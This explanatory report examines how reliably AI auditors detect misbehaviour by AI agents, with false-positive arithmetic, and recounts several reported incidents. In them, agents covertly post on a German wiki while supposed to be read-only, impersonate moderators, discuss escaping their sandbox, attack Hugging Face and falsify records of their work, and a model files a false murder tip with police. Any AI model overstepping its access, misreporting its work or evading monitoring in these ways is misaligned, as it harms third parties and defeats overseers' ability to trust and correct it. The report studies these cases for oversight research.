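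*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measures how often AI auditors are right. METR's doubts about its analysts prompted the study, which used transcripts from METR's tests of AI agents. Human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in these transcripts. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the work.

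At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and about 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). The sandbagging result may not carry over to real cases, because researchers typically produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that chose to sandbag might leave different traces.

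An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5,000 of 100,000 honest transcripts. At half an hour each, checking them would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of work for one employee. An operator that suspended every flagged agent without checking would punish agents for 5,000 honest runs.

Suppose the operator also has 1,000 transcripts that contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 800 of them, so a flagged transcript has about a 14% chance of containing sandbagging. If only 100 transcripts contained it, the chance would fall to 1.6%.

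The errors also accumulate against any agent that works long enough. If an honest agent produces 50 transcripts and the auditor's mistakes are independent, the auditor has a 92% chance of flagging at least one. A rule that removed an agent after a single flag would eventually remove almost every agent.

Companies already search far larger collections. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. A 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 24 million false alarms. Keeping them below 1,000 would have required a rate of about one in 481,000, so Anthropic presumably searched for something much more specific than misbehaviour in general.

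Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The standard way to make that estimate is

share guilty = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example with 1,000 guilty transcripts, the auditor flags 5.74% of the total, and the formula correctly estimates that about 1% are guilty. But if the false-positive rate rises to 6% and the operator doesn't notice, the auditor flags 6.73%, and the estimate rises to 2.3%. An enemy who planted convincing evidence in one honest transcript in a hundred would have about the same effect. When misbehaviour is rare, even the average depends heavily on knowing the false-positive rate precisely.

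Hall and Thompson have not yet answered whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, the question METR's investigation raised most sharply. They say they are beginning to work on it.

### Anonymous posts on a German wiki

METR could trace messages to their authors because OpenAI had given it the transcripts, but Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) had only the messages. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they reported on 4 September that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on an old, nearly abandoned German wiki. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up online. They were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers. The researchers think these agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

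Much of the case for blaming OpenAI's agents rested on account names. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE gives the example "OpenAIResearcher". An impersonator would use such names too, so they are weak evidence of whether the posts came from OpenAI or from somebody impersonating its agents, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

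SiliconANGLE also reports that much of the activity came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies, and an impersonator could rent a server there.

The timing is better evidence. Internet addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited. Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company found the board and probably intervened. The wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, so a hoaxer could have seen the first visits and stopped in response. But a hoaxer would also have needed a reason to write thousands of dull posts about lookup tasks on a site that hardly anyone read, and to tell nobody about it.

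OpenAI could settle the question by matching the posts to its own transcripts. Von Arx and colleagues point out that they could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their chains of thought, which remained inside the company. Even the number of agents is uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-given names, but one agent might have used several names, or several agents might have shared one.

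According to Von Arx and colleagues, agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, who had been deleting the agents' pages. This made the wiki's edit history, the main evidence, less reliable, because a deletion or warning under a moderator's name might have come from an agent. Researchers who separated human edits from AI edits by name could blame a volunteer for an agent's actions or leave an agent's post out of the data. An AI monitor reading the same history might trust the false moderator more than the other accounts.

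Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites. Reuters lists a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Attribution became harder once the story was public, because anyone could then copy the agents' peculiar way of writing, which an impersonator before September would have had to invent. The most useful posts are therefore those that a site's own records date to before the announcement.

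The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the edits. That may be too strong, since the visits in June suggest that somebody at the company had found the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues' timeline also includes a security alert at OpenAI on 27 June about unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced the activity to evaluations, took that as a reason not to worry, and let the run continue. Less than two weeks later, agents attacked Hugging Face.

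### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI system can also give false evidence when no enemy is involved. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

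The tip went to spam, so it seems not to have harmed the investigation. A more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police would have struggled to find out that a language model had written it, because the proof was in Anthropic's records.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the form, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of misbehaviour on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and said it had notified each government agency involved. Anthropic also cut off live web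 access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The model had a form to fill in and treated a murder inquiry as practice material, without a grudge or anything to gain. An AI monitor with a form for reporting suspicious colleagues might make the same kind of mistake, especially if its instructions implied that a good monitor finds something to report.

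### Impersonation and the search for framing

None of these cases is known to involve anyone framing an AI monitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own work to make themselves look better. The agents on the wiki pretended to be people in authority, but Von Arx and colleagues do not present this as an attempt to get another agent punished.

The Hugging Face agents came to fear impersonation. On 13 July, one announced on the message board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off something it had not intended. Another agent wondered in its reasoning whether somebody was doing this maliciously, since anyone could post under any name. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. METR found that by the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed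 messages.

A signature on the board proved only that a message came from whoever had first published the key under that name, so an impostor who published first could have kept the name. METR also found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so a forger might not have needed the key.

The closest case to framing was an exercise at the AI Security Institute in which one team hid sandbagging models and another tried to find them. The first team caused false alarms in the second team's detector, which made the second team lose confidence in it.

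It is hard to know how much to infer from the lack of real cases, because none of METR's twelve searches looked specifically for an agent planting evidence against another. The searches covered attacks, secret communication, deception of humans, and agents tampering with their own transcripts.
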